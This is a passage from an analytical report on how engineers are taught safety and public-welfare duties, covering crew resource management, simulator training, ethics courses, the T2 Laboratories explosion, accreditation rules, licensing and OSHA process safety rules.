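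This result does not mean that CRM failed. All the aviators had the training throughout the period, and a programme that prevented the same share of accidents every year would leave the rate just as flat. Tactical aircraft also had only about 13 such accidents a year, and chance alone would move that figure between roughly 6 and 20, so nobody could reliably detect a change that saved two or three aircraft a year. Wars and new aircraft also changed how the Navy flew. If an organisation with hundreds of accidents to count cannot tell whether its training prevents them, a chemical company with one explosion in its history cannot tell from its own record either.

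The evidence on behaviour is better but covers a short time. According to O'Connor and colleagues, five studies of naval aviators observed improved crew skills, but only immediately after training. Research on airline pilots found that their attitudes to CRM became less positive over time, even among those who took refresher courses.

### Simulators in nuclear power

Nuclear operators rehearse emergencies in simulated control rooms. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted more realistic training. Its *Task I.A.4* included among its aims practice with combinations of failures and errors, and better diagnosis by operators. An instructor can simulate two pumps stopping at once while an instrument gives a false reading, a combination an operator may never experience in a real plant. The IAEA (2021), the United Nations'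 nuclear agency, describes simulator training as standard practice worldwide for control room staff, covering normal operation, emergencies, supervision and teamwork.

This wide use does not rest on strong evidence that the training works. An NRC report on simulators that copy a particular plant's control room found strong technical grounds for using them in licensing examinations, but called the case for training "less well grounded empirically". For training, it relied on expert opinion that simulators give the most effective training when instructors use them properly. The difference makes sense because an examination only has to show whether a crew can handle an emergency today, while training has to build skills that last and carry over to emergencies nobody scripted.

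Scoring a crew's performance in a simulator is difficult. *Review of methods related to assessing human performance in nuclear power plant*, a survey of simulator studies, notes that meaningful measures are often hard to find. Accident rates cannot serve as a measure either, because core damage is too rare.

### Pressure, debriefing and repetition

A simulator does not have to look exactly like the workplace. *The Limits of Realism* (Darby, 2011), a review of a book on flight simulation, suggests that high fidelity may not be the best measure of effective training. For safety decisions, conflicting demands probably matter more than realistic surroundings. The game Contents Under Pressure consists mostly of cards and meters, but a player who prepares for the flood loses production and may annoy the boss. A perfect replica of the control room would give trainees poor practice at such decisions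 if they knew the instructor wanted them to shut the plant down.

Players also need to find out what their decisions led to. In the pilot study *Criteria Conundrum*, Ritz, Stransky and colleagues (2023) interviewed three students about their priorities, had them play the game, and then showed them how their play differed from those priorities. All three said feedback during the game had been critical to their decisions, and some thought their play was closer to what they would really do than their answers in the first interview. Stransky and colleagues (2020) advise teachers to discuss the game with students afterwards, especially where decisions in the game differ from those in case studies. This is sensible advice, but none of these studies compared classes with and without a discussion.

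Aviation has a more developed method of debriefing. Instructors at European airlines can use NOTECHS to score a set of observable behaviours during a flight, so the pilot hears about specific things they did or failed to do instead of a general comment about teamwork. O'Connor and colleagues recommend something similar for the Navy, because aviators who know the principles may not apply them in the aircraft unless they have seen clear examples of good and poor conduct and had a chance to practise.

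Repetition matters because unused skills fade. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on keeping skills, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimated that people who don't use a skill involving physical movement lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. A yearly refresher would therefore come well after people had lost half their gains in accuracy, unless they used the skill in between. Routine flights give pilots practice in talking to each other, but seldom in dealing with an engine fire.

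Nobody knows whether the ability to choose safety under pressure fades at the same rate. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) found that mental skills faded more than physical ones, which is a bad sign for decision-making. More recent experiments with complex simulations found only small losses after eight weeks, possibly because people learn complex tasks more deeply. Stransky, Hill and colleagues report that an earlier study of Contents Under Pressure found changes in moral reasoning only while students were playing.

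Engineers usually face emergencies in teams, and a team's skills can fade differently from an individual's. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students in teams of three to respond to a simulated oil rig explosion. Over two days, the students practised both as a team, with one role each, and alone, doing every job. When they returned after an average of 73 days without practice, teams whose members first did a mission alone, lasting ten minutes at most, lost less skill than teams that started together.

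If this holds for real crews, companies could protect much of a team's skill with short individual sessions, which are cheaper and easier to schedule than full exercises. But the finding comes from one laboratory experiment with 27 teams, and there is little else to compare it with. The researchers' search of papers published from 2012 to mid-2024 found 67 on how individuals lose skills and only three on how teams do.

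## Teaching the duty to protect the public

Engineering societies' codes of ethics put the public's safety before the employer's interests. Rehearsing a decision does not teach engineers this priority, which applies when an employer wants to take a risk anyway.

### What the codes require

The 1980 code of the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, which became ABET, required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". Engineers often call this rule the paramountcy clause. If someone overruled an engineer's judgment and the public was in danger, the code also required the engineer to tell the employer or client what could happen and notify "other proper authority". In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) treats this responsibility as central to an engineer's professional duties.

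The first canon in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has almost the same wording. Design World, an engineering magazine, describes it as a duty that comes with the role, so engineers have obligations that other people may not share.

Suppose an engineer finds serious cracks in a beam of an occupied building, and the owner refuses to close it. The engineer should first tell the owner, preferably in writing, that the beam could fail. If the owner still refuses, the engineer should call the city's building department.

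The duty to hold public safety paramount still allows engineers to accept some risk. Every designer who follows a building code accepts a small chance of collapse, and no code of ethics forbids that. The duty to speak up applies when the danger is greater than the profession accepts, and engineers can disagree about when that is. They may also have little time to act. The engineers who advised against launching Challenger had only one night to find someone else to tell after their managers overruled them.

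The duty also matters when nobody overrules the engineer. The project engineer at the Hyatt Regency, for example, vouched for a connection without calculating its strength. A course that concentrates on whistleblowers may leave students unprepared for this more ordinary failure.

### How engineers learn the duty

Some universities have a separate course on engineering ethics. Others rely on a general ethics or philosophy course, or put short ethics modules into technical courses. For example, a structural design teacher could follow a lesson on load factors by discussing what to do if a client asks for a smaller beam than the calculation allows.

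Engineering teachers do not always emphasise the duty to protect the public. *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)* (Freeborn, Sweeney and Major, 2026) reports a survey of 38 engineering teachers at the University of Alabama, 20 of whom said they covered ethics in their courses. Those 20 mostly described contracts, laws, standards and professional integrity, and only a few mentioned public safety. Only 15 of the 38 clearly remembered ethics from their own engineering education.

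The sociologist Erin Cech reported in an interview that only about a third of employed US engineers had training in their responsibility for public welfare during their engineering degrees (University of Michigan, *Educating people first engineers*, 2024).

In Canada, new engineers can also take part in the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer, a ceremony that dates from the 1920s and has a text by Rudyard Kipling. They accept an obligation in front of other engineers and receive an iron or steel ring to wear on the little finger of the working hand. The ring might remind them of the duty long after they have forgotten a lecture, but none of the studies described below tested this, because they measured only teaching.

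### Cech's panel study

Cech followed 245 students who started engineering in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. In their first and third years, the students rated how important several things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). The average ratings were:

| Importance to a successful career | Year 1 | Year 3 |
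|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

Cech asked students to rate what mattered to them personally, on a scale from 1 to 4, and those ratings fell too. Between the first and fourth years, improving society dropped from 3.32 to 3.24, and helping people in need from 3.11 to 2.89. This suggests that students' own values changed, and that they didn't only learn that employers reward other things.

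The students thought their programmes emphasised technical subjects more than ethics, social issues and policy. Those who saw less emphasis on the non-technical subjects in their first year tended to lose more interest in them later. Cech concludes that the lack of emphasis caused the decline in interest.

That conclusion is too strong. Students' views of their programmes, together with their gender and college, explained only about 4% of the variation in how much their career ratings changed. Students reported both their programme's emphasis on ethics and their own values, so those who cared more about the public may have noticed ethics teaching more. The rating for professional and ethical responsibilities, the item closest to the paramountcy clause, fell by only 0.12, and how strongly a programme emphasised ethics did not significantly predict that change.

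The final paper, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), used a larger sample of 326 students. All four measures of concern for the public fell significantly between the first year and the later surveys. The last survey reached graduates in engineering jobs 18 months after they finished. Cech describes the results in an NSPE interview, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014).

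Cech blames three beliefs in engineering culture. The first is that engineers should keep social and political questions out of technical work. The second is that technical skills are separate from social skills and matter more. The third is that success reflects talent and effort, which makes it easier to see other people's disadvantages as their own fault. Cech would like teachers to put questions about public welfare into ordinary homework and exams and to grade the answers, so that students treat such questions as part of engineering.

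The surveys are weaker evidence for this explanation than for the decline itself. The 2010 analysis included only students who stayed in engineering, so it cannot show whether students in other subjects changed in the same way over those years. First-year students also started with very high ratings, which had more room to fall than to rise. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes the four institutions as mostly white and wealthy. Wilson and Bowen planned to ask engineering students at five California State University campuses the same questions every year from autumn 2025.

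### A survey of first-year students in three countries

Frye and Streiner (2026), in *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, used Cech's three career questions with 1,675 first-year students in the United States, the Netherlands and China. They also asked what kind of ethics teaching the students had received. Their results give an odds ratio for each kind, which compares the odds of a higher rating among students who had the teaching with the odds among those who did not:

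| Type of ethics teaching | Professional and ethical responsibilities | Consequences of technology | How people use machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics modules in other courses | 1.76* | 1.21* | 1.49* |
| Ethics course for technical professions | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.46* |
| General ethics or philosophy course | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

*Statistically significant.

If 40% of students without modules gave the top rating, an odds ratio of 1.76 would mean that about 54% of students with modules did. The odds would rise from 0.67 (40 to 60) to 1.17, but students with modules would be about 35% more likely to give the top rating, not 76%.

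Frye and Streiner conclude that modules are the most effective form of ethics teaching. But they surveyed each student only once, so they cannot tell whether the modules raised the ratings. Students who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to remember a module or to choose courses that had one. Schools and universities that include ethics in technical courses may also differ in other ways.

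Differences between countries could also distort the comparison. American students gave the highest ratings, and 1,040 of the 1,675 students were at the University of Pittsburgh. If modules were more common there than at the Dutch and Chinese universities, students who had taken them would tend to give higher ratings even if the modules had no effect. Frye and Streiner do not say whether they adjusted the odds ratios for country.

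The figures for separate courses are also uncertain. An odds ratio of 1.38 may reflect a real effect that the survey was too small to confirm, so the results do not show that modules work better than a dedicated engineering ethics course. Frye and Streiner recommend surveying students before and after instruction.

### What makes ethics teaching more effective

Researchers have done before-and-after studies and controlled comparisons of training in a related field, research integrity, which deals with matters such as authorship, data and experiments on people. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 of these studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, which means that an average person after training scored higher than about 70% of people without it.

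| What the studies measured | Average effect | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.64 | 28 |
| Judgment about ethical problems | 0.41 | 23 |
| Attitudes | 0.46 | 6 |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 | 13 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 5 |

The figure for behaviour looks encouraging, but it comes from only 121 people and includes what they planned to do and how confident they felt. The figure for judgment falls to 0.33 after a correction for studies that seem to have gone unpublished.

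The style of teaching made the biggest difference. In some courses, students discussed what would be right in a case without considering the emotions and pressures involved. In others, they worked out how they would handle the problem themselves, for example in a role play. The first kind improved judgment by an average of 0.13, compared with 0.63 for the second. Yet in a European survey cited by Katsarov and colleagues, half of 99 research integrity teachers called case discussion the best approach.

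Teaching a code of ethics helped students learn the rules, especially when they applied them to cases, but it did not improve their judgment. Across all outcomes combined, courses that left codes out did better than courses that covered them superficially. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that people may resist conclusions they did not reach themselves. A teacher could therefore give students a difficult case first and introduce the code after they have argued about it.

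Longer training did not reliably produce better judgment or knowledge, although courses under five hours had smaller effects when the researchers pooled all outcomes. Courses that used more teaching methods also tended to have smaller effects, possibly because they spent too little time on each.

The comparison of teaching styles deserves more confidence than the other findings. Katsarov and colleagues chose their final statistical models from hundreds they tried, and with 23 results on judgment, a model with several factors can fit well by chance. But practical teaching also had a clear advantage in the simple averages, and that advantage remained when they left out individual studies.

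The findings concern research integrity, and a researcher tempted to drop inconvenient data faces a different problem from an engineer whose employer refuses to shut down a plant. They still support putting engineering students in the decision-maker's position, as Contents Under Pressure does.

### Tests of moral reasoning

Many studies of ethics teaching use the Defining Issues Test. In one of its dilemmas, a woman dying of cancer asks a doctor for a dose of painkiller that would probably hasten her death. Test takers rate and rank considerations such as whether the doctor would be legally responsible. The test is based on Kohlberg's levels of moral reasoning, and a higher score means a person gives more weight to universal principles and less to self-interest, laws or convention.

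*How Good Is Engineering Students' Moral Reasoning?* (Francois, Mehrabi Kochenbyoki and colleagues, 2019), a master's course project in Lausanne, pooled 27 studies of engineering students. Their moral reasoning scores rose over the course of their degree, but less than those of students in most other subjects, including humanities and business. Ethics courses longer than four weeks improved scores, but short modules, typically two lectures within another course, did not seem to.

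This appears to contradict the 2026 survey, in which modules did best, but the two measured different things. Two lectures could convince students that ethics matters in engineering without changing how they reason about a dying patient. The test may also be too general to detect what students learn in a short course. Katsarov and colleagues found no significant gain on the Defining Issues Test in any study they included, even where other measures improved a lot.

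The Engineering and Science Issues Test uses technical dilemmas instead, and Freeborn and colleagues gave it to the 38 Alabama teachers. For each of six dilemmas, a person ranks the four most important considerations, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the share of points that go to universal principles. Someone who ranks such principles first and third in every dilemma gets 6 of every 10 points, a score of 0.60.

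Teachers who covered ethics in their courses averaged 0.42 on the main measure, and those who did not averaged 0.40. The gap was wider on a second score, which also penalizes self-interested reasoning, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few teachers, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one on the second score. Both groups scored lower on the main measure than the student groups in earlier studies, which averaged between 0.46 and 0.57. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that teachers' attachment to rules and conventions could help explain the decline that Cech found.

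Low scores would be worrying if low scorers protected the public less, but the test cannot show whether they do. In a dilemma about industrial lubricants leaking into groundwater, 24 of the 38 teachers put a conventional consideration first, and only 8 chose a universal principle. An engineer who reports the leak because the law requires it protects the town's water just as well as one who reasons from justice. The paramountcy clause is itself a rule in a professional code. Principles matter more when a technology is too new to have rules.

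### Showing software developers a code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, affects decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short ethical scenarios. Some participants first reviewed the code and were told to consider it.

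Participants who were shown the code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from the others. Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told their university, NC State (2018), that keeping the code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

In the same data, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same thing, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022). The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics. If the effect is real, it would be a reason to teach the duty alongside failure cases.

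The experiment tested the effect of a brief look at a code just before answering questions, not the effect of years of professional training or of a code that engineers can lose their licence for breaking. But it is good evidence against relying on a code that employees read once when they join a company, and it fits Katsarov and colleagues' finding that codes improve knowledge more than judgment.

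### Whether a duty can be taught

Sceptics can argue that people's characters are largely fixed by the time they reach university, and that those who do wrong usually know it. *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Practice* (2026) makes a related criticism of engineering degrees, arguing that universities have treated misconduct as a lack of knowledge, and have become better at teaching awareness and judgment than at developing the intention to act and the ability to follow through. An engineer who keeps quiet after a manager overrules a warning may understand the code but fear losing their job.

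In Project Syndicate's *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, the philosopher Peter Singer notes that researchers have found that, on a range of issues, philosophers who specialise in ethics behave no better than other professors. This seems to support people who doubt that ethics can be taught, but Singer does not accept that it shows ethical reasoning is powerless. The comparison cannot show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else, and most of them teach theories rather than rehearse a particular duty.

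Engineering teachers also need students to learn how to recognise a danger, put the warning in writing, and know which authority to call if nobody listens. This is a narrower task than making people good, and teachers can teach these steps like any other procedure. Knowing the steps does not remove the fear of losing a job, but it makes speaking up less lonely and confusing.

Surveys of working engineers give some support to this view. Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022), in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape…*, found that engineers who had this training as undergraduates felt better prepared for such problems. When they considered an ethical dilemma, they were less likely to feel uncomfortable about reporting it or to expect colleagues to respect them less for doing so. In the survey that Cech described to the University of Michigan, courses in engineering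 degrees had a robust link to how engineers understood their responsibilities, but training at work and in professional societies did not.

The most direct evidence on whether trained engineers act on ethical issues comes from a survey of over 500 employed engineers, which Goldenkoff and Cech describe in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* Engineers with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action. If both percentages refer to all the engineers surveyed, most of the difference in action arose because trained engineers were more likely to notice an issue. Among those who noticed one, trained engineers would have been only about 17% more likely to act (1.52 / 1.30 = 1.17).

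Teaching engineers to recognise a problem may therefore do more good than urging them to be brave. But these engineers were reporting their own past, and those who cared most about the public may have sought out the training or remembered it better. The survey also missed any dangers that neither group noticed.

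## Accreditation, licences and employer rules

A teacher can add hazard analysis, failure cases and rehearsed decisions to a course, but students elsewhere may never get them unless the teaching is compulsory. In the United States, ABET can refuse to accredit a degree that leaves out a topic, state boards decide who may offer engineering work to the public, and safety regulators can require companies to analyse hazards and train staff. An explosion in Florida led to a change in the accreditation rules and revealed a gap in the rules for employers.

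### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville that made a petrol additive from sodium metal and other chemicals. On 19 December 2007 its reactor overheated, probably because the cooling failed, and burst. The explosion killed four people, including one of the two owners, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that the root cause was the company's failure to recognise that the reaction could run out of control.

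One owner was a chemist and the other a chemical engineer, and neither had worked with reactive processes before. The chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported that the temperature never went above 380 °F (193 °C). When the Chemical Safety Board had a laboratory repeat the recipe, a second, more violent reaction between the sodium and the solvent began above 390 °F (199 °C).

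The small reactor was also a poor guide to cooling. It needed no cooling, because a small vessel loses heat easily through its walls. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, more than 9,000 times as much. If the two had the same shape, the large one had only about a twentieth as much wall area per gallon.

Three of the first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly, and one of them ran out of control. The owners adjusted the recipe, and from the 42nd batch they made each batch a third larger. They completed 133 batches of that size without an explosion. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out an explosion rate of one in 44 batches, or about one every 15 weeks at three batches a week.

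### A new rule for universities

The Chemical Safety Board attributed the owners' ignorance of reactive hazards partly to their education. The chemical engineer had a bachelor's degree and was active on an advisory board for the university's chemical engineering curriculum, but most American degrees in the subject did not specifically teach students to recognise these hazards. The Board cited a 2006 survey in which 11% of 180 departments required process safety education. Ford and colleagues report the same survey as 21% of 102 departments. Both figures come to about 20 departments, so the Board's figure apparently counts the 78 that did not reply as having no requirement.

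In 2009 the Chemical Safety Board asked AIChE and ABET to add reactive hazards to the requirements for chemical engineering degrees. AIChE proposed a broader rule covering all process hazards, and ABET approved it in October 2011, according to the Board's *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* (2012). The 2025–26 requirements say that students must use science to design, analyse and control processes, and they explicitly include the hazards of those processes.

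The rule requires less than the "proficiency" described in the Board's announcement. According to ASCE's commentary on the civil engineering rules, a university meets ABET's requirements for a particular branch of engineering by covering the topics to the intended level, and does not have to test whether students learned them.

A better degree might not have saved T2 either. One of its design consultants said a HAZOP was needed, but the Board found no evidence that the company did one. Teaching helps engineers who do not know about a danger, but it does less for a company that goes ahead despite a warning. Teaching is also slow, since a student who entered university in autumn 2012 would have graduated in 2016, more than eight years after the explosion.

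### What chemical engineering departments changed

Surveys compiled by Ford and colleagues suggest that many more departments now require a course in process safety:

| Year | Departments that replied | Share requiring a process safety course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% |

The surveys used different samples, and departments that care about process safety were probably more likely to reply. The 2023 survey also included Canada. With samples this small, chance alone could explain the jump between 2012 and 2014. It is much less likely to explain the whole rise, since the number of departments known to require a course doubled from about 21 to 42.

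It is unclear how much of the rise is due to the 2011 rule. Only one of the surveys came before it, so they cannot show whether the share was already growing. AIChE had also been producing teaching materials and running workshops for years, and Ford and colleagues note that process safety education has developed similarly in other countries. American accreditation is therefore unlikely to have been the only cause.

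The rule does not require a separate course. In 2023, 46% of departments taught process safety only within other courses, 22% only in a required course, and 22% in both ways. The departments that did both had the largest classes, so the share with a required course is higher when counted by student. Among the graduating students whom the survey could classify, 59% were in departments with a required course.

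### Depth, time and teachers

Departments that taught process safety only within other courses expected students to learn fewer skills, and to learn them less thoroughly, than departments with a required course on it. This surprised Ford and colleagues, because a department could set the same expectations either way. One possible explanation is that when process safety is a small part of several courses, no single teacher has to make sure students can do a complete hazard analysis.

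Some departments rely on AIChE's online safety modules. *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs*, by Ford, Aurand and colleagues, describes a panel that considered how students working alone online could learn a subject built on open-ended design problems. Departments requiring 6 to 15 modules were, on average across ten skills, nine percentage points more likely than those requiring none to expect students to apply and analyse what they learned. But only 19 departments required that many, and the survey recorded what teachers expected rather than what students could do.

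Teachers' most common complaint was lack of time. Twenty-four respondents from departments without a separate course said it was hard to fit process safety in, and one said the university was already asking for cuts of about 15 credits. A process safety course is usually three credits. Scheduling is also difficult because students need most of their core courses before they can follow process safety, but they need process safety before the final-year project in which they design a plant.

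Many teachers have also never worked in a plant. Some bring in guest speakers from industry, and several respondents thought these speakers connected better with students. Students lack plant experience too. One teacher reported that students often could not think of a single way that flow in a pipe might reverse, although HAZOP's guide words are meant to bring up this kind of deviation. Another doubted that a university could teach plant operations credibly at all. Ford and colleagues' senior co-author says that complaints about staffing these courses have not changed since 1990.

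ABET's *Proposed Changes to the Criteria* (2025) would keep the clause on hazards. It would also require chemical engineering teachers to have had training in teaching methods within the past six years, but it would not require any of them to have worked in industry. If ABET adopts the changes, they will first apply to reviews in 2027–28.

In a 2021 poll by CEP, AIChE's magazine, 77% of the readers who responded felt that they had not received adequate process safety education as undergraduates. Forty per cent had received none and another 37% less than a semester. These also add up to 77%, so the first figure may simply be the share who had less than a semester. The respondents had graduated over several decades, and the poll did not separate out recent graduates, so it is weak evidence about today's degrees.

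### Risk and resilience in civil engineering degrees

Besides the general outcomes for all engineering degrees, ABET sets rules for each branch, and these differ considerably. In ABET's 2025–26 criteria they include:

| Degree | Required content on safety and risk |
|---|---|
| Chemical | The hazards associated with processes |
| Civil | Principles of risk and resilience; applying a code of ethics to dilemmas; professional responsibilities, including licensure and safety |
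| Software | Security, verification and validation, with no mention of hazards, risk or safety |

Resilience is a system's ability to withstand an extreme event and recover efficiently. ASCE suggests teaching it by comparing road networks with and without alternative routes, or by studying how a city recovered from a disaster. To cover risk, a hydrology teacher could discuss variation in river flows. ASCE says students need to study each topic in only one context. A degree could therefore comply without teaching students how to estimate the probability of a rare failure.

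ASCE also publishes a *Civil Engineering Body of Knowledge*, a longer list of what engineers should know before they take charge of work. In 2017–18, the average civil engineering programme covered 69% of the third edition's outcomes in dedicated, required courses. With electives and broader courses included, the average rose to 91%, but only 6% of programmes covered every outcome. Some of the shortfall arose because ASCE did not publish the third edition until 2019. About 31% of the same programmes covered all of the second edition.

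Programmes most often missed a group of outcomes that included numerical methods, sustainability and engineering economics. Numerical methods matter here because engineers use them to simulate rare events that they cannot calculate directly. As with the accreditation rules, a matching course shows only that students had a chance to learn the material.

ASCE reviews the list every eight years and then reviews the accreditation criteria to match. Nolen, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Engineering Body of Knowledge, 4th Edition*, describe a draft that makes resilience a separate outcome and adds another on artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies. The committee expects more technologies to emerge before the next revision, so it wants to include guidance on how engineers can decide for themselves what to study in the meantime.

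### Licences

A licence depends on what the individual applicant has shown. NCEES (2023) counted 44,079 people taking the first of the two US licensing examinations in 2021–22 and 26,369 taking the second, the professional examination.

States also ask other people to confirm the applicant's experience. According to a comparison of neighbouring states' rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature, Iowa asks for five references, three of them from licensed engineers, and at least one referee must have supervised the applicant. Michigan stopped asking for five references in 2017 but still requires someone to verify the experience.

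Licensed engineers put a personal seal on the plans they are responsible for, and they can lose their licence for careless work, as two engineers did after the Hyatt Regency collapse. Accreditation carries no equivalent penalty, since engineers keep their degrees even if they approve a dangerous design.

To set the content of the civil engineering licensing exam, NCEES surveys practitioners about which topics matter for competent work, and it revises the content every five to seven years, according to ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations*. This keeps the questions close to everyday practice. But most practitioners have never seen a catastrophic failure, so a survey may undervalue the knowledge needed to prevent one.

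Many engineers never need a licence because some states exempt employees of manufacturers and certain utilities, on the reasoning that the company, not the individual, is responsible for its products and plants. Most chemical engineers work for such companies. American universities awarded at least 8,697 bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering in 2022, about 23 times the number of people who took the chemical version of the professional examination for the first time in 2022–23. The two groups are different people, since candidates have usually worked for some years, but on these figures fewer than one graduate in 20 would ever take the examination.

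Massachusetts narrowed its licensing exemption after a gas accident in the Merrimack Valley in September 2018. A utility was replacing an old gas main, and the sensors that controlled the pressure were still attached to the old pipe. When workers disconnected that pipe, the sensors registered falling pressure, the control valves opened, and high-pressure gas flowed into homes. The fires and explosions killed one person. State law had not required a licensed engineer to approve the plans. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended ending the exemption for utilities, and the state did so.

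A licensed engineer might have noticed the sensors, but the accident doesn't show that one would have. The engineers responsible for the Hyatt Regency walkways had licences, and none of them calculated the strength of the connection. Comparing accident rates would not show whether licensing works either, because licensed engineers mostly design buildings and bridges while exempt engineers mostly work on factories and products. A fair test would need similar work done under different licensing rules, and enough failures to compare.

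### The licensing examination for software engineers

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and NCEES introduced a national professional exam for them in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Texas licensing board and two bodies of the electrical and computing society IEEE developed the exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

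Few people took the software examination. NCEES reported 81 candidates over the first five sittings, and 19 people registered for April 2018. In one year, 16 people took it for the first time, compared with between 866 and 1,022 for each of the three mechanical engineering examinations. NCEES reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its committee considered whether numbers might grow, then recommended withdrawing the software examination, which was last held in April 2019.

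The argument for licensing is that software now controls aircraft, medical devices and chemical plants, so a mistake can kill as many people as a badly designed walkway. A licence would make one named person answerable for the software, and would give that person a reason to refuse approval and a way to explain the refusal to an employer.

The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. A licensing examination needs an agreed set of methods that work. Structural engineers have load factors and tested material strengths, but software engineers have fewer methods that can show a program is safe, as Butler and Finelli's calculations suggest. An examination might therefore have given the public too much confidence in the engineers who passed it.

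The low numbers are weak evidence for either side. Most software engineers write programs for their employer or for sale, and neither usually requires a licensed engineer's seal, so they had little reason to spend months preparing for an exam that would not change what they were allowed to do. A licence for AI engineers would face the same problem unless a law reserved some of the work for licence holders.

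### Rules for employers

The third approach puts the duty on the company. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the Process Safety Management standard, which followed a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 employees. The standard applies to processes with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, or more than 10,000 pounds of flammable material.

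Harding, Harding and Montagna summarise the standard's requirements in *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety*. A company must evaluate its hazards with an approved method such as HAZOP, train operating staff in the process, and review changes to chemicals, equipment or procedures before making them. It must investigate any incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophe. It must also involve employees in the hazard analysis and audit the programme at least every three years. Even if the company keeps a chemical's identity secret, it must reveal the properties employees need to know to evaluate the hazards.

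These duties reach people that accreditation and licences miss, such as operators without a degree and engineers who graduated before 2011. Staff learn about the plant where they work, and the company has to keep training them. The managers who set the deadlines are also responsible for the hazard analysis. But the training requirement covers operating staff, so a company could comply even if its design engineers knew little about reactive chemicals. Harding and colleagues suggest that universities use the standard as a checklist of what to teach.

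It is hard to tell from injury figures whether the standard works. In 2013, American chemical manufacturers had two recordable injuries per 100 workers, compared with four in manufacturing as a whole. But most such injuries come from everyday accidents, and a plant with few of them can still explode. People also don't always follow the rules, as the skipped review at Geismar shows.

Several of the standard's duties cover what went wrong at T2. A thorough HAZOP would probably have shown that the company needed to test the reaction at higher temperatures. Investigating the fifth batch, which ran out of control, could have revealed how little margin the cooling had. A review before the 42nd batch would have had to consider whether the cooling and the pressure relief could handle a third more material.

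But the standard did not cover the step that exploded. T2 used none of the listed chemicals, and OSHA's tests showed that the mixture did not meet the legal definition of a flammable liquid, which depends on how easily the vapour ignites. The danger came from how the ingredients reacted together, which a list of individual chemicals can easily miss.

T2 was not unusual in this. In an earlier study, the Chemical Safety Board identified 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001. The accidents killed 108 people, and more than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor a similar programme at the Environmental Protection Agency covered. In 2002 the Board recommended that both agencies extend their rules to more reactive hazards, but neither had fully done so when the Board reported on T2 in 2009.

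## Measuring whether the teaching works

More chemical engineering students have to study process safety now than in 2006, but that does not show whether plants are safer. To judge a claim that safety teaching works, a reader needs to know what the researchers measured, because a course can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four levels of outcome

Training researchers often sort outcomes into four levels, following Donald Kirkpatrick. Suppose a university starts a course on HAZOP. First, the students may like it. Second, they may learn from it, for instance how to explain that a stopped pump could let liquid flow backwards. Third, they may behave differently at work, for instance by asking about reverse flow when everyone else wants to finish the meeting. Fourth, the plants where they work may have fewer accidents.

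Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Students can enjoy a lecture and still forget it, or know every guide word and still not speak up in a meeting.

Most studies of engineering education measure only whether students liked the teaching or learned from it. The failure case project mainly collected opinions, the studies of Contents Under Pressure measured reasoning and priorities, and most of the ethics research used ratings or tests. A few surveys asked working engineers what they had done, but relied on their memories. The surveys compiled by Ford and colleagues do not measure any of the four levels. In 2022, for example, 97% of the departments that replied covered process safety in the final-year design course, but that figure doesn't show what their students could do afterwards.

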